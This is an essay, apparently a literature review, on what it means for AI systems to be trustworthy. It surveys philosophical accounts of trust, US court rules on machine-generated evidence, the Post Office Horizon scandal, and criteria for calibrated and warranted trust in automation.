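In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado (2022) thinks AI, like a telescope, is above all a technology for finding things out, because people design and use it especially to increase what they can know. He concludes that only epistemic trust, a term he takes from Torsten Wilholt, could suit it. This means trusting something strictly for its capacity to provide information or convey knowledge.

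Epistemic trust is reliance on something as a source of information. The driver of a bulldozer relies on it to shift earth but doesn't learn anything from it, whereas a patient who accepts a skin program's score comes to believe something about her mole. She can trust the program for information without thinking that it will look after her, as she might think a nurse would. Alvarado therefore says that trust in AI can't be modelled on trust between people generally, on trust in medicines, or on trust in doctors as people who provide care.

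Unlike Ryan, he doesn't think that relying on a machine because of the evidence must fall short of trust. But he leaves open whether any AI system deserves epistemic trust, and he warns against inferring that a practice is acceptable because it is common, since corruption is common too.

Alvarado's restriction suits a diagnostic program better than it suits a machine that acts. A self-driving car has to recognise a cyclist and then brake, and an autonomous weapon has to classify a truck and then fire at it. He could say that people may trust such machines to recognise things and merely rely on them to act, but a passenger in the car presumably wants to know whether to trust the whole machine. Thermometers raise the opposite problem. They only provide information, so people who believe their readings would seem to trust them epistemically. It is hard to see what would distinguish a thermometer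 that deserved this trust from one that was merely reliable.

### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that being trustworthy can't just mean working as designed. Their example is a program for diagnosing cancer that is designed so badly that it can't recognise the simplest tumours. The program works exactly as its designers planned, but it ought to recognise simple tumours whatever they had in mind, and it is less trustworthy than a program that can.

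Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, is strongly disposed to feed the children and keep an eye on them. They think that functions bring obligations, so an AI system, which has a function, can have obligations without having promised anything. As Choi summarises the account in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, an AI system is trustworthy with regard to a task if it has an obligation to complete the task and a strong enough disposition to do so. Both the required strength of the disposition and the range of tasks that matter depend on the context.

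The obligation is what separates trustworthiness from reliability. Kant's habits were reliable, but he had no obligation to keep to them.

An artefact's design function is what its designer intended it to do, even if it never works. It may also have an etiological function, which depends on the history of things of its kind. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and people still make knives because earlier knives cut. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. People have kept making diagnostic programs because earlier ones found tumours, so a program that can't find them is malfunctioning even if it matches its design.

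They think this also explains which properties belong on companies' and governments' long lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. A property belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to fulfil its function. A program that scores loan applicants should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know why they were turned down to improve their chances. A program that diagnoses cancer may not have to be explainable to patients, most of whom couldn't follow the explanation.

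One objection is that people give machines their functions, so the obligations must belong to people. Simion and Kelp can reply that an etiological function, which comes from a thing's history, doesn't depend on what the designer intended and can even override it. But that history consists largely of people buying, copying and improving things they found useful. And a program that fails, like a heart that stops, doesn't seem to wrong anyone. Perhaps the account and the objection are both right, and the program itself should meet a standard, but only people can answer for its failure to do so.

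History may also be a bad standard for what a machine ought to do. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be just to the extent that being just is part of how such systems function when they do what explains their continued existence. Suppose that loan programs have survived because they make money for banks, and that unfair programs make as much as fair ones. Fairness would then not be part of their function, and an unfair program could be fully trustworthy. A wholly new kind of machine would have no history, so only its designers' intentions could determine what it ought to do, and the problem of bad design would return. Simion and Kelp might reply that few machines are wholly new.

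Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds the account very promising for cancer diagnosis, where the program's function is to represent something. He doubts that it can be extended, at least straightforwardly, to systems with other kinds of function. An autonomous weapon seems to be one of these, since it is built to attack targets as well as identify them.

### Trustworthy or merely reliable

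Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the term "trustworthy AI", but they accept that accounts based purely on evidence and performance do not easily separate trustworthy systems from merely reliable ones. A woman can estimate from the age of her laptop's battery whether it will last through a meeting, and decide to rely on it. If trust consists only of such estimates, it is hard to say how it differs from reliance. Ferrario's group answers that people do not monitor what they trust, but whether this distinguishes trust well enough depends on what one already thinks trust is. Philosophers disagree about both what trust means and which relationships are examples of it, so they can't test a definition by checking whether it covers the right examples.

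Zanotti and colleagues therefore ask what use the notion of trustworthy AI has. The European guidelines contain seven requirements, and accuracy and resistance to attack come under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. Others concern privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it is reliable and also meets ethical requirements like these. They point out that some programs for detecting skin cancer perform significantly worse on dark skin, and that when an opaque program makes a wrong diagnosis, it may be unclear who is responsible. The point about responsibility supports their definition better, because a program that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin.

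Zanotti and colleagues say that trust in people and trust in AI are different notions, but that both begin with reliability and add an ethical guarantee for the person taking a risk. If you climb a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it, you can take some comfort from the colleague's moral obligation not to let you fall. Fairness and human oversight are meant to give similar comfort to people whose diagnosis or prison sentence depends partly on a program. Zanotti and colleagues think AI needs its own notion of trust, unlike lifts and thermostats, because it makes important decisions with considerable autonomy, often in ways that nobody can follow.

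The comparison with Jessie is imperfect, because her obligation gives her a reason to hold on to the ladder. If a program treats people fairly, it does so because its developers chose suitable data and tested the results, not because it owes people fairness. The comfort therefore seems to come from the developers.

One could stretch the word "reliable" to cover fairness and transparency, which would avoid suggesting that machines can take responsibility. Zanotti and colleagues object that this would encourage people to treat ethical problems as technical ones for engineers to solve at the design stage, but calling the system "trustworthy" seems just as likely to do that. They also say that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability, but Nguyen's frightened beginner relies on her rope without trusting it, and she is as vulnerable as anyone.

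### When the operator leaves

Bob both operates his program and trusts it, so the operator-removal test has to be about someone else, such as his patient.

If she never questions her X-ray result, her trust, as Nguyen defines it, could continue after Bob leaves. It could also continue if his program were replaced with a useless one, so Nguyen's account passes the test only if it includes a standard for when a thing deserves to go unquestioned. A sound rope would meet such a standard no matter which competent climber used it.

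Ferrario's account still depends on people. The patient hasn't monitored the program, because Bob did it for her. Ferrario's definition of appropriate reliance in medical decisions also requires someone who can recognise the program's mistakes and use his own judgement instead. If Bob left and wasn't replaced, nobody would catch those mistakes before they affected patients' treatment.

Alvarado's account passes when the capacity to inform belongs to the program. The skin model that had learned from doctors' ink marks would fail.

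Simion and Kelp's account offers the strongest case for trusting a machine apart from its operators, since a program can keep its function and dispositions whoever uses it. However, they judge whether something functions properly by how it works in normal conditions. For a program that assesses photographs of skin, these probably include a nurse who can focus a camera. A hospital could replace that nurse with another, but it would still need one.

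For Zanotti and colleagues, a program could be trustworthy in one hospital but not in another that ran the same code without human oversight. Hanhart and Zohar give people an even larger role, because in their view the parties to trust are the developers, regulators and hospitals behind a program. Fei Song (2023) argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, a reply to Simion and Kelp, that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthiness in the other agents involved. If Song is right, nobody can tell whether an AI system is trustworthy by examining the technology alone.

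## The view that trust belongs to people and machine together, and how courts apply it

If Song is right, we should judge the whole arrangement in which people use a program. On the third view of trust, trustworthiness belongs to the program together with the people who build, run and oversee it and the procedures they follow. Suppose a hospital has a good skin program and a careful nurse, but gives her a phone whose camera the developer never tested. The program works as well as before and the nurse does her job properly, but patients shouldn't trust what the hospital tells them about their moles.

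### From the output to the people behind it

*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, a 2025 paper by Caltagirone, Conover and four colleagues, including the philosopher Federica Russo, defends a version of this view. It starts from a position close to Ryan's, that trust in the full sense exists only between people, and then extends trust to machines by analogy. Someone who accepts an algorithm's output implicitly accepts the process that produced it, and people designed that process. Those designers belong to a network that also includes producers and regulators. Calling a machine trustworthy is therefore a claim about the whole network, of which the machine is one part.

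They want scientists to stop calling a model reliable as if that were a fact about the model alone. Reliability also depends on who is using the model, for what purpose and under what conditions. For example, the accuracy of the program that had learned from surgical ink depended on whether a doctor had marked the lesion.

Caltagirone and colleagues sometimes say that trust emerges from the network, but elsewhere they say that when we trust an artefact we trust its designers, and that even a sophisticated machine shouldn't count as trustworthy in itself. If trusting a machine only means trusting its designers, the third view is the same as the first.

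The first and third views can differ in cases like the untested camera. Someone who asked only whether the designers and the nurse were trustworthy would find nothing wrong. Ryan could say that somebody at the hospital should have checked the phones, and he would often be right. But nobody could discover that without looking at how the parts fit together, which only the third view requires.

The paper also recommends that legislators define trustworthy AI in a way that covers everyone involved in making it and in producing the information it uses. It cites a suspicion that official talk of trustworthiness is partly a strategy to get people to use AI more, and concludes that new rules should address AI's reliability rather than try to increase trust in it.

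### Giving a machine discretion

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, says more about who owes what to whom. In his example, a doctor has to decide whether a frail patient should have a particular treatment. She used to rely on a few readily available facts and her own observations. Now she relies largely on a colour-coded risk score that the hospital's software calculates from the patient's records. Nickel says she has given the software discretionary authority. He takes the idea of discretion from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought it meant authority to answer a question that no rule made in advance can settle.

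On this account, the doctor trusts the software if she is disposed to give it this authority because of what she expects from it. She predicts that it will do its job and thinks that it should, because that is what it is for. A doctor doesn't trust the software if she follows its score only because she has no other good option, or if she thinks well of it but gives it no weight in her decisions.

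Simion and Kelp also derive an "ought" from a machine's function, but they think the machine itself has the obligation. Nickel says the moral obligation falls on the people who designed and deployed the software. They must make sure that it answers the question properly, and they owe this to the doctor whose authority it has taken over. They took on the commitment when they invited her trust. The invitation need not be an explicit promise, because Nickel also counts social and emotional cues in an interface. He cites advice to developers that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people start to trust it.

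This answers Ryan's worry that talk of trusting machines lets people escape responsibility. A company that encourages doctors to trust its program takes on a duty it wouldn't otherwise have. Nickel also thinks his account improves on that of Ferrario's group, which treats trust as largely a matter of not checking. He reads their account as implying that a doctor who stops checking and turns out to be wrong is solely to blame.

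If the duty depends on an invitation to trust, its scope can be unclear. For example, a developer could display a risk score in bright red but print "not for diagnostic use" beneath it. Nickel could say that the red number still invites trust, but it would be hard to say how much. The patient, moreover, hasn't handed any authority to the software. Nickel says that the software's makers owe care to her too, but the doctor's transfer of authority doesn't explain why.

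He offers four questions for judging whether trust in a medical program is sound. What question has the doctor handed over? Are there good reasons for handing it over, such as fewer mistakes, lower costs or more consistent decisions? Does the doctor have access to those reasons? And does the program's authority stop where it should? The third question can reveal a problem that no accuracy test would find. If managers secretly use the same program to compare doctors' performance, and a doctor would object if she knew, her trust in it is unsound even when every score is correct.

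Nickel leaves open whether trust in a program is ultimately trust in the people who made it. He recognizes that the two can differ, since good engineers sometimes produce bad programs, and the reverse also happens. He suggests that the doctor trusts the makers through the program, much as a concertgoer can form an opinion of a composer from the music without knowing the composer's name.

### Whether a network is too diffuse

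A doctor who trusts a network may not know the people in it. Some philosophers think this rules out trust, because they can't take her particular reliance into account and she knows nothing about their motives. Nickel replies with the example of someone stuck at home in quarantine who orders everything online. She never sees the people who deliver her parcels and can't tell their voices apart on the intercom, but she comes to trust whoever brings them.

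This seems right about parcels, since one person carries each parcel to the door and the customer soon knows whether it has arrived. But the doctor may never find out whether a risk score was correct, and no single person produced it. Nickel's example shows that people can trust strangers in a role they understand. It is weaker support for trusting a large group whose roles they don't understand.

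Blame is even harder to assign. *Trust in Medical AI* (Materne, Canali and Chiffi, 2025) describes a British phone app that works as an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. It takes readings from a glucose monitor and directs a pump to give insulin automatically. If a patient receives a dangerous dose, the fault might lie with the monitor, the app, the pump, the phone's battery or whoever taught the patient to use them, and each company can blame the others. Nickel suspects that gaps in responsibility arise more from the number of people involved than from treating the machine as a person. This supports his case against Ryan, but it also strengthens the objection to networks.

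A defender of the third view can reply that a large network may still contain specific duties. The monitor's maker invited trust in the monitor's readings, the app's developer in the app's doses, and the clinic in the training it gave. After an accident, investigators can ask which invitation was unjustified. This works well if somebody divided up the duties beforehand and kept records, but badly if everyone did what they had undertaken to do and the combination still failed. Caltagirone and colleagues admit that their view doesn't automatically settle who is legally responsible for what an AI system produces.

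When a prosecutor wants a jury to rely on a machine's result, a judge has to decide whether the jury may hear it and who, if anyone, must answer questions about it.

### When the analyst doesn't come to court

The Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* in 2004, the Supreme Court has applied this right to "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those that people make with a prosecution in mind. If the person who made such a statement doesn't testify, prosecutors generally can't use it to prove what she asserted unless she is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her.

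In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used three sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a powder was cocaine, and no analyst testified. The state argued that the results of neutral scientific testing were reliable enough without cross-examination. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination, and that a judge can't skip this step because the evidence already seems reliable. He added that the defendant didn't know which tests the analysts had performed, or whether interpreting the results had required judgment.

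Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, a laboratory reported that a driver's blood contained 0.21 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres. The analyst who had signed the report was on unpaid leave, and the prosecution didn't say why. It instead called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had not watched this test. New Mexico's highest court had allowed this because it thought the analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that it was the right sample and that he had followed the procedure. The driver was entitled to question him about these statements, and perhaps about why he was on leave.

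*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned an expert who gave his own opinion about some drugs but based it on the notes of an analyst who had left the laboratory. The Court held that when an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the body that drafts federal evidence rules, most lower courts that have considered how far the decision goes think it bars an expert from relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report at all, while others think it bars him only from disclosing the report to the jury.

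These decisions support something like the first view. Neither a laboratory's good record nor a colleague who can vouch for its methods replaces the person who did the work.

The Court has been much less demanding about machines. In *Melendez-Diaz* it said that prosecutors need not call everyone whose evidence might bear on the accuracy of a testing device. In *Bullcoming* Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the case didn't involve a machine's printout on its own. Earlier, in *United States v. Washington* (2007), the director of a toxicology laboratory had testified about data from machines that other people had operated. A federal appeals court held that the machines had produced the data, so the technicians had made no statement about the driver's blood on which he could cross-examine them.

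The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, leads to the same result, because under the federal rules only a person can make a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man said he had been on the Mexican side of the border when agents arrested him. The prosecution produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court accepted that a marker placed by hand would have been hearsay, but ruled that this one was not because the program had placed it automatically.

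Oddly, this means that the more of its work a laboratory automates, the less its staff have to answer for in court. A defendant can insist on questioning an analyst who certifies the amount of alcohol in a blood sample, but he may not be able to question anyone if a machine prints the same number and nobody certifies it. It makes some sense to excuse a technician who loads samples, because she may have nothing useful to say about the machine's software, but it doesn't follow that nobody should be questioned.

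### Machines as sources of testimony

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that lawyers had overlooked the problem because they thought of evidence as coming either from witnesses or from objects. A program that reports a match between two DNA samples is making a claim, unlike a bloody knife, and a jury that believes the claim is relying on the program's credibility.

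Human witnesses can lie, misperceive, misremember or express themselves badly, and courts use oaths and cross-examination to guard against this. Roth thinks machines have dangers of their own. A program may give false results because of its design or what it learned. It may also analyse its data wrongly or express a result misleadingly. An oath would be pointless for a machine, so she proposes other safeguards, such as standards for design and operation, access to the software before trial, and disclosure of earlier results that contradict the one in court. In some cases a programmer might have to testify. She also argues that some machines could count as witnesses against a defendant under the Sixth Amendment, which would give the defendant a right to challenge their credibility by means like these.

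A 2016 New York murder case shows why someone needs to look inside the program. Two programs interpreted the prosecution's very small DNA sample. STRmix linked it to the defendant, Oral Hillary, but TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was later acquitted. No human witness had misreported anything, so cross-examining the technicians would probably not have revealed which program was right.

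Not everyone accepts Roth's starting point. In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida lawyer told the federal committee that AI outputs aren't testimony because they express no human opinion. This is plausible as a definition of "testimony", but a false DNA match could mislead a jury just as badly whether or not it fit the definition.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal rules already cover experts who use AI. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that her testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that she has reliably applied reliable methods. The rules leave a gap when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an article abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant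 as the culprit. The committee's example is a person who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

Such evidence does have to be authenticated. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". But the standard of proof for authenticity is lower than for an expert's reliability, and an authentic output can still be wrong.

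In 2025 the committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. According to the wording printed by Bexis (2025), a legal blogger, the rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had given it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted eight to one to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

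In public comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, while others thought there was no problem yet to solve. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. A trial lawyers' group feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts they would need. One submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that Rule 702 was written for human experts, and that judges would have to adapt its vocabulary to models and algorithms.

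In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft, which replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence". It kept Rule 702's requirements but spelled them out, and added that the other side must receive reasonable notice. The biggest change was that a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives set by people. The draft also excluded facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

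In its explanatory note, the committee says that judges should usually exclude machine results that nobody can explain, but that an expert could overcome the difficulty by showing how the machine was trained and that its error rate is low. The committee also recognises that the expert might satisfy the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. Since jurors can't watch a machine being cross-examined, the committee suggests that judges warn them not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

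This draft comes close to the third view. Unlike in *Bullcoming*, the expert doesn't have to be the analyst who ran the program, but she must answer for the method. The judge also considers the training data, the testing and whether the other side has had a fair chance to examine the system. Tests could replace a human expert only in exceptional cases, and people would still have to run them and present the results to the court.

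None of this is law. In May 2026 the committee decided to hear from specialists before seeking another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

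### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Rule 707 would require a test of the method when no witness testifies. English courts have long used a much weaker check, presuming that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt a speedometer or traffic lights, but it proved much more dangerous when applied to an accounting system used in thousands of post offices.

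From 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It thought the requirement was burdensome and did little good, partly because most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed it in 1999, which left computers covered by the old presumption that a machine was working properly.

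In the same year the Post Office began installing Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to cover any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay it and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of which the Post Office had brought itself.

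In these cases the presumption in Horizon's favour also counted against the subpostmasters who operated it, because if the system was right about the missing money, they had either taken it or lost it. To challenge the presumption, they needed evidence that Horizon had gone wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's problems before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

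The presumption doesn't explain all these convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, some to avoid a more serious charge, so no court examined Horizon's reliability in their cases. At Misra's trial the prosecution also relied on testimony from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, so a knowledgeable person answered for the machine. The defence cross-examined him but didn't know what to ask. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

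A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office in the civil courts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems, although the prosecutions depended on Horizon's figures. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in May 2024.

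The Horizon case makes it hard to argue that trust in people can simply replace trust in a machine. The judges and juries had people to trust, but those people knew more about Horizon's faults than they said. The case doesn't support trusting the machine alone either. The defendants needed the log of known errors and somebody able to interpret it. A rule that gave them both would have been more useful than a presumption that the computer was working properly or an engineer's confident testimony.

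Several lawyers and computer scientists have proposed such a rule. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, by Paul Marshall and colleagues, suggests that a party relying on a computer should first disclose the computer's known defects and how its owners manage them, and should have to prove that it is reliable if the disclosure raises doubts. This would take little work for a well-run system, whose owners should already have the records. The rule would be harder to apply to systems such as chatbots, whose developers may have no comparable list of faults.

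In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted to leave out everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs, so it had much the same problem of definition as the American committee. The consultation closed in April 2025 with the presumption still in force.

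## When trust in an automated system is appropriate

A court that presumes a computer was working trusts it before seeing evidence that it deserves trust. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several criteria for when trust in an automated system is appropriate. Some concern how a person's trust relates to the system's performance, and others concern the evidence for that performance.

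### Matching trust to performance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Too much trust can be disastrous. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and didn't take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Too little trust can also be harmful. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Designers should therefore try to make trust appropriate rather than simply increase it.

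Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Suppose a program that checks skin for melanoma catches 95 of every 100 cases. A nurse who expects it to catch about 95 is well calibrated, one who expects 99 trusts it too much, and one who expects 70 trusts it too little.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of performance. Suppose that the program catches 95 per cent of melanomas in good photographs, 80 per cent in dim ones and 50 per cent in blurred ones, and that a nurse expects 77, 75 and 73 per cent. If the three kinds of photograph are equally common, she is right on average, but she will trust the program too little on good photographs and too much on blurred ones.

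Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A nurse's trust has high functional specificity if she trusts the program to find melanomas but not a rarer cancer that it often misses. Her trust also has high temporal specificity if she trusts the program's scores less after someone scratches the camera lens. If she went only by the program's record over the past year, her trust would have neither.

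These criteria help to describe some mistakes more precisely than "too much trust" and "too little trust" do. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Some of these programs give so many unhelpful warnings that doctors override most of them, including important ones. Wong and colleagues call this under-trust. But a doctor who thinks most warnings are useless may be right, and her mistake is then a failure of resolution, because she treats all warnings alike.

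A person can trust automation appropriately without having a suspicious temperament. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. One study is not much evidence, but Lee and See think trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances.

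The criteria are easier to state than to meet. The nurse needs to know how the program performs on each kind of photograph, but its maker may have published only one overall figure. Someone can also be perfectly calibrated about a terrible program. If the nurse is well calibrated, she knows what to expect from the program, but whether she should act on its scores also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

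### Trusting a system to keep a contract

Someone's trust can also be well calibrated by luck. A doctor might trust a program because its screens look professional, and the program might happen to be as accurate as she thinks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to argue that we should ask what caused the trust as well as how much there is.

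According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person trusts an AI model to keep a particular contract if she thinks the model can keep it and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract might be to classify moles correctly, to treat people of different races equally, or to keep records private. It also includes the setting, because a program may classify moles well in one clinic and badly in another. The word "contract" comes from work on trust between people, including Katherine Hawley's. A program hasn't agreed to anything, but Jacovi and colleagues like the word because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

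Stating the contract can show that a program with a poor overall record still deserves some trust. Suppose that a program predicts whether people will repay loans and is right half the time, no better than a coin. A loan officer then learns that it is right about 80 per cent of salaried applicants and 20 per cent of self-employed ones, who apply in equal numbers. The program is no more accurate than before, but she can now trust its predictions about salaried applicants, because she knows where to expect the mistakes. (She could also do well with the self-employed by believing the opposite of what it predicts.)

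Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. A doctor might trust a diagnostic program because its screens are attractive. Attractive screens often accompany good models, since developers with large budgets tend to produce both. But making the program's diagnoses worse would not change her trust, so her trust is unwarranted even if the program never fails. To detect unwarranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring how much people trust a system, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

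Trust can also be warranted without being calibrated. A doctor's trust might rise and fall with the program's accuracy but always be too high. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) says that most warranted trust is likely to be appropriate, but that some appropriate trust is unwarranted.

The causal criterion is less demanding than it sounds. Jacovi and colleagues require only that changing what the system can do could in theory change someone's trust in it. Nearly anyone would stop trusting a skin program that called every mole a melanoma, even the doctor who likes its screens. A useful version would have to set how small a decline she must notice, and how soon. Doctors may not discover a missed melanoma for a year, so even an attentive doctor might keep trusting a program long after it got worse.

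Few patients, however, have any evidence about the program's accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can gain warranted trust by proxy, through an expert's opinion. A patient's trust can then depend on the program's quality if the hospital monitors the program and would withdraw it if it got worse. If nobody monitors it, her trust depends only on the hospital's reputation. An international panel on medical AI agreed in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* that people should promote only warranted trust, but it used the term more loosely, for trust that is justified, plausible and well grounded, without settling what the grounds should be.

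### Reliability without understanding

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain when it is appropriate to trust computer simulations. A large simulation takes more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque. If scientists had to check every step, they could hardly ever be justified in believing a simulation's result.

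Durán and Formanek reply that justification doesn't require following the steps. They adapt Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if a reliable machine made today's good cup than if an unreliable one made it by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Similarly, Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

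Goldman doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require scientists to have reasons to believe it is. They describe four grounds for attributing reliability to a simulation.

The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the intended mathematical problem, and validation compares its results with the world. When the election forecasters simulated voters and checked whether their program recovered the right parameters, they were doing something close to verification. Comparing the forecast with the vote in November was validation.

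The second ground is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. Researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with two programs, one representing individual people and their contacts, and the other representing whole populations and the travel between them. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both simulations, though 5 to 10 per cent more of the population fell ill in the second. This suggests that the timing didn't depend on how either program represented people. But both programs started from the same conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have skewed both results in the same way.

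The third ground is the history of successful and unsuccessful uses. Programmers keep and improve methods that have worked and abandon those that have failed, so a simulation built from established methods inherits some of their credibility. The fourth is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions behind a simulation and notice when a result falls outside the range they expected. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak ground by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they think it matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce.

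These grounds don't require anyone to understand how a particular result came about, but they do require trust in other methods, such as the statistics behind a validation test, and those methods must be justified too. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this series of justifications ends. They also don't say how to weigh conflicting grounds, as when a program passes its validation tests but its results astonish the experts.

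In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine learning and puts more weight on whether a program fits with established science. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original result evidently reflected a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the program's output could justify calling anyone a criminal. No accepted science connects crime with the shape of a mouth, and whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the program did not take into account.

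He is surely right about the conclusion, but the example also shows that a claim of reliability is incomplete unless it specifies the task. This program reliably sorted those two sets of photographs but had no track record of identifying criminals in the street. Jacovi and colleagues would say that Wu and Zhang tested the program on one contract and claimed success on a different one.

A program can also be reliable in one place and unreliable elsewhere. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best, although it had done well in the United States. (He adds that IBM's claims for it were often exaggerated.)

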